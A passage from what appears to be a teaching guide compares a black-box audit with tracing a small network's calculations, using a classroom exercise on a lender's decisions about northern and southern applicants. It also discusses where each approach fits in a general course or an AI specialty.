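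The ease of the search doesn't carry over. The network with two copies of h2 introduces students to this difficulty, and a teacher can increase it by hiding the formulas from half the class. That half gets a spreadsheet with locked formulas and may only enter applicants and read the decisions, while the other half gets the original network written out in full. Using the 25 cards, students with the spreadsheet can discover that the lender approves 16 northerners and 6 southerners, but no number of test cases will show them whether the sheet contains one h2 or two. Students with the written-out network can identify h2 immediately, but they won't know how many people it affects until they count.

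For students who take only the general course, the outside audit is the better use of limited time. It needs less mathematics and works on products they already use, although it goes beyond HS-ALG-IM-10, which doesn't require students to audit companies' private systems. Tracing fits the AI specialty, where students already have to work through a neuron's calculations and could use a loan application as the example.
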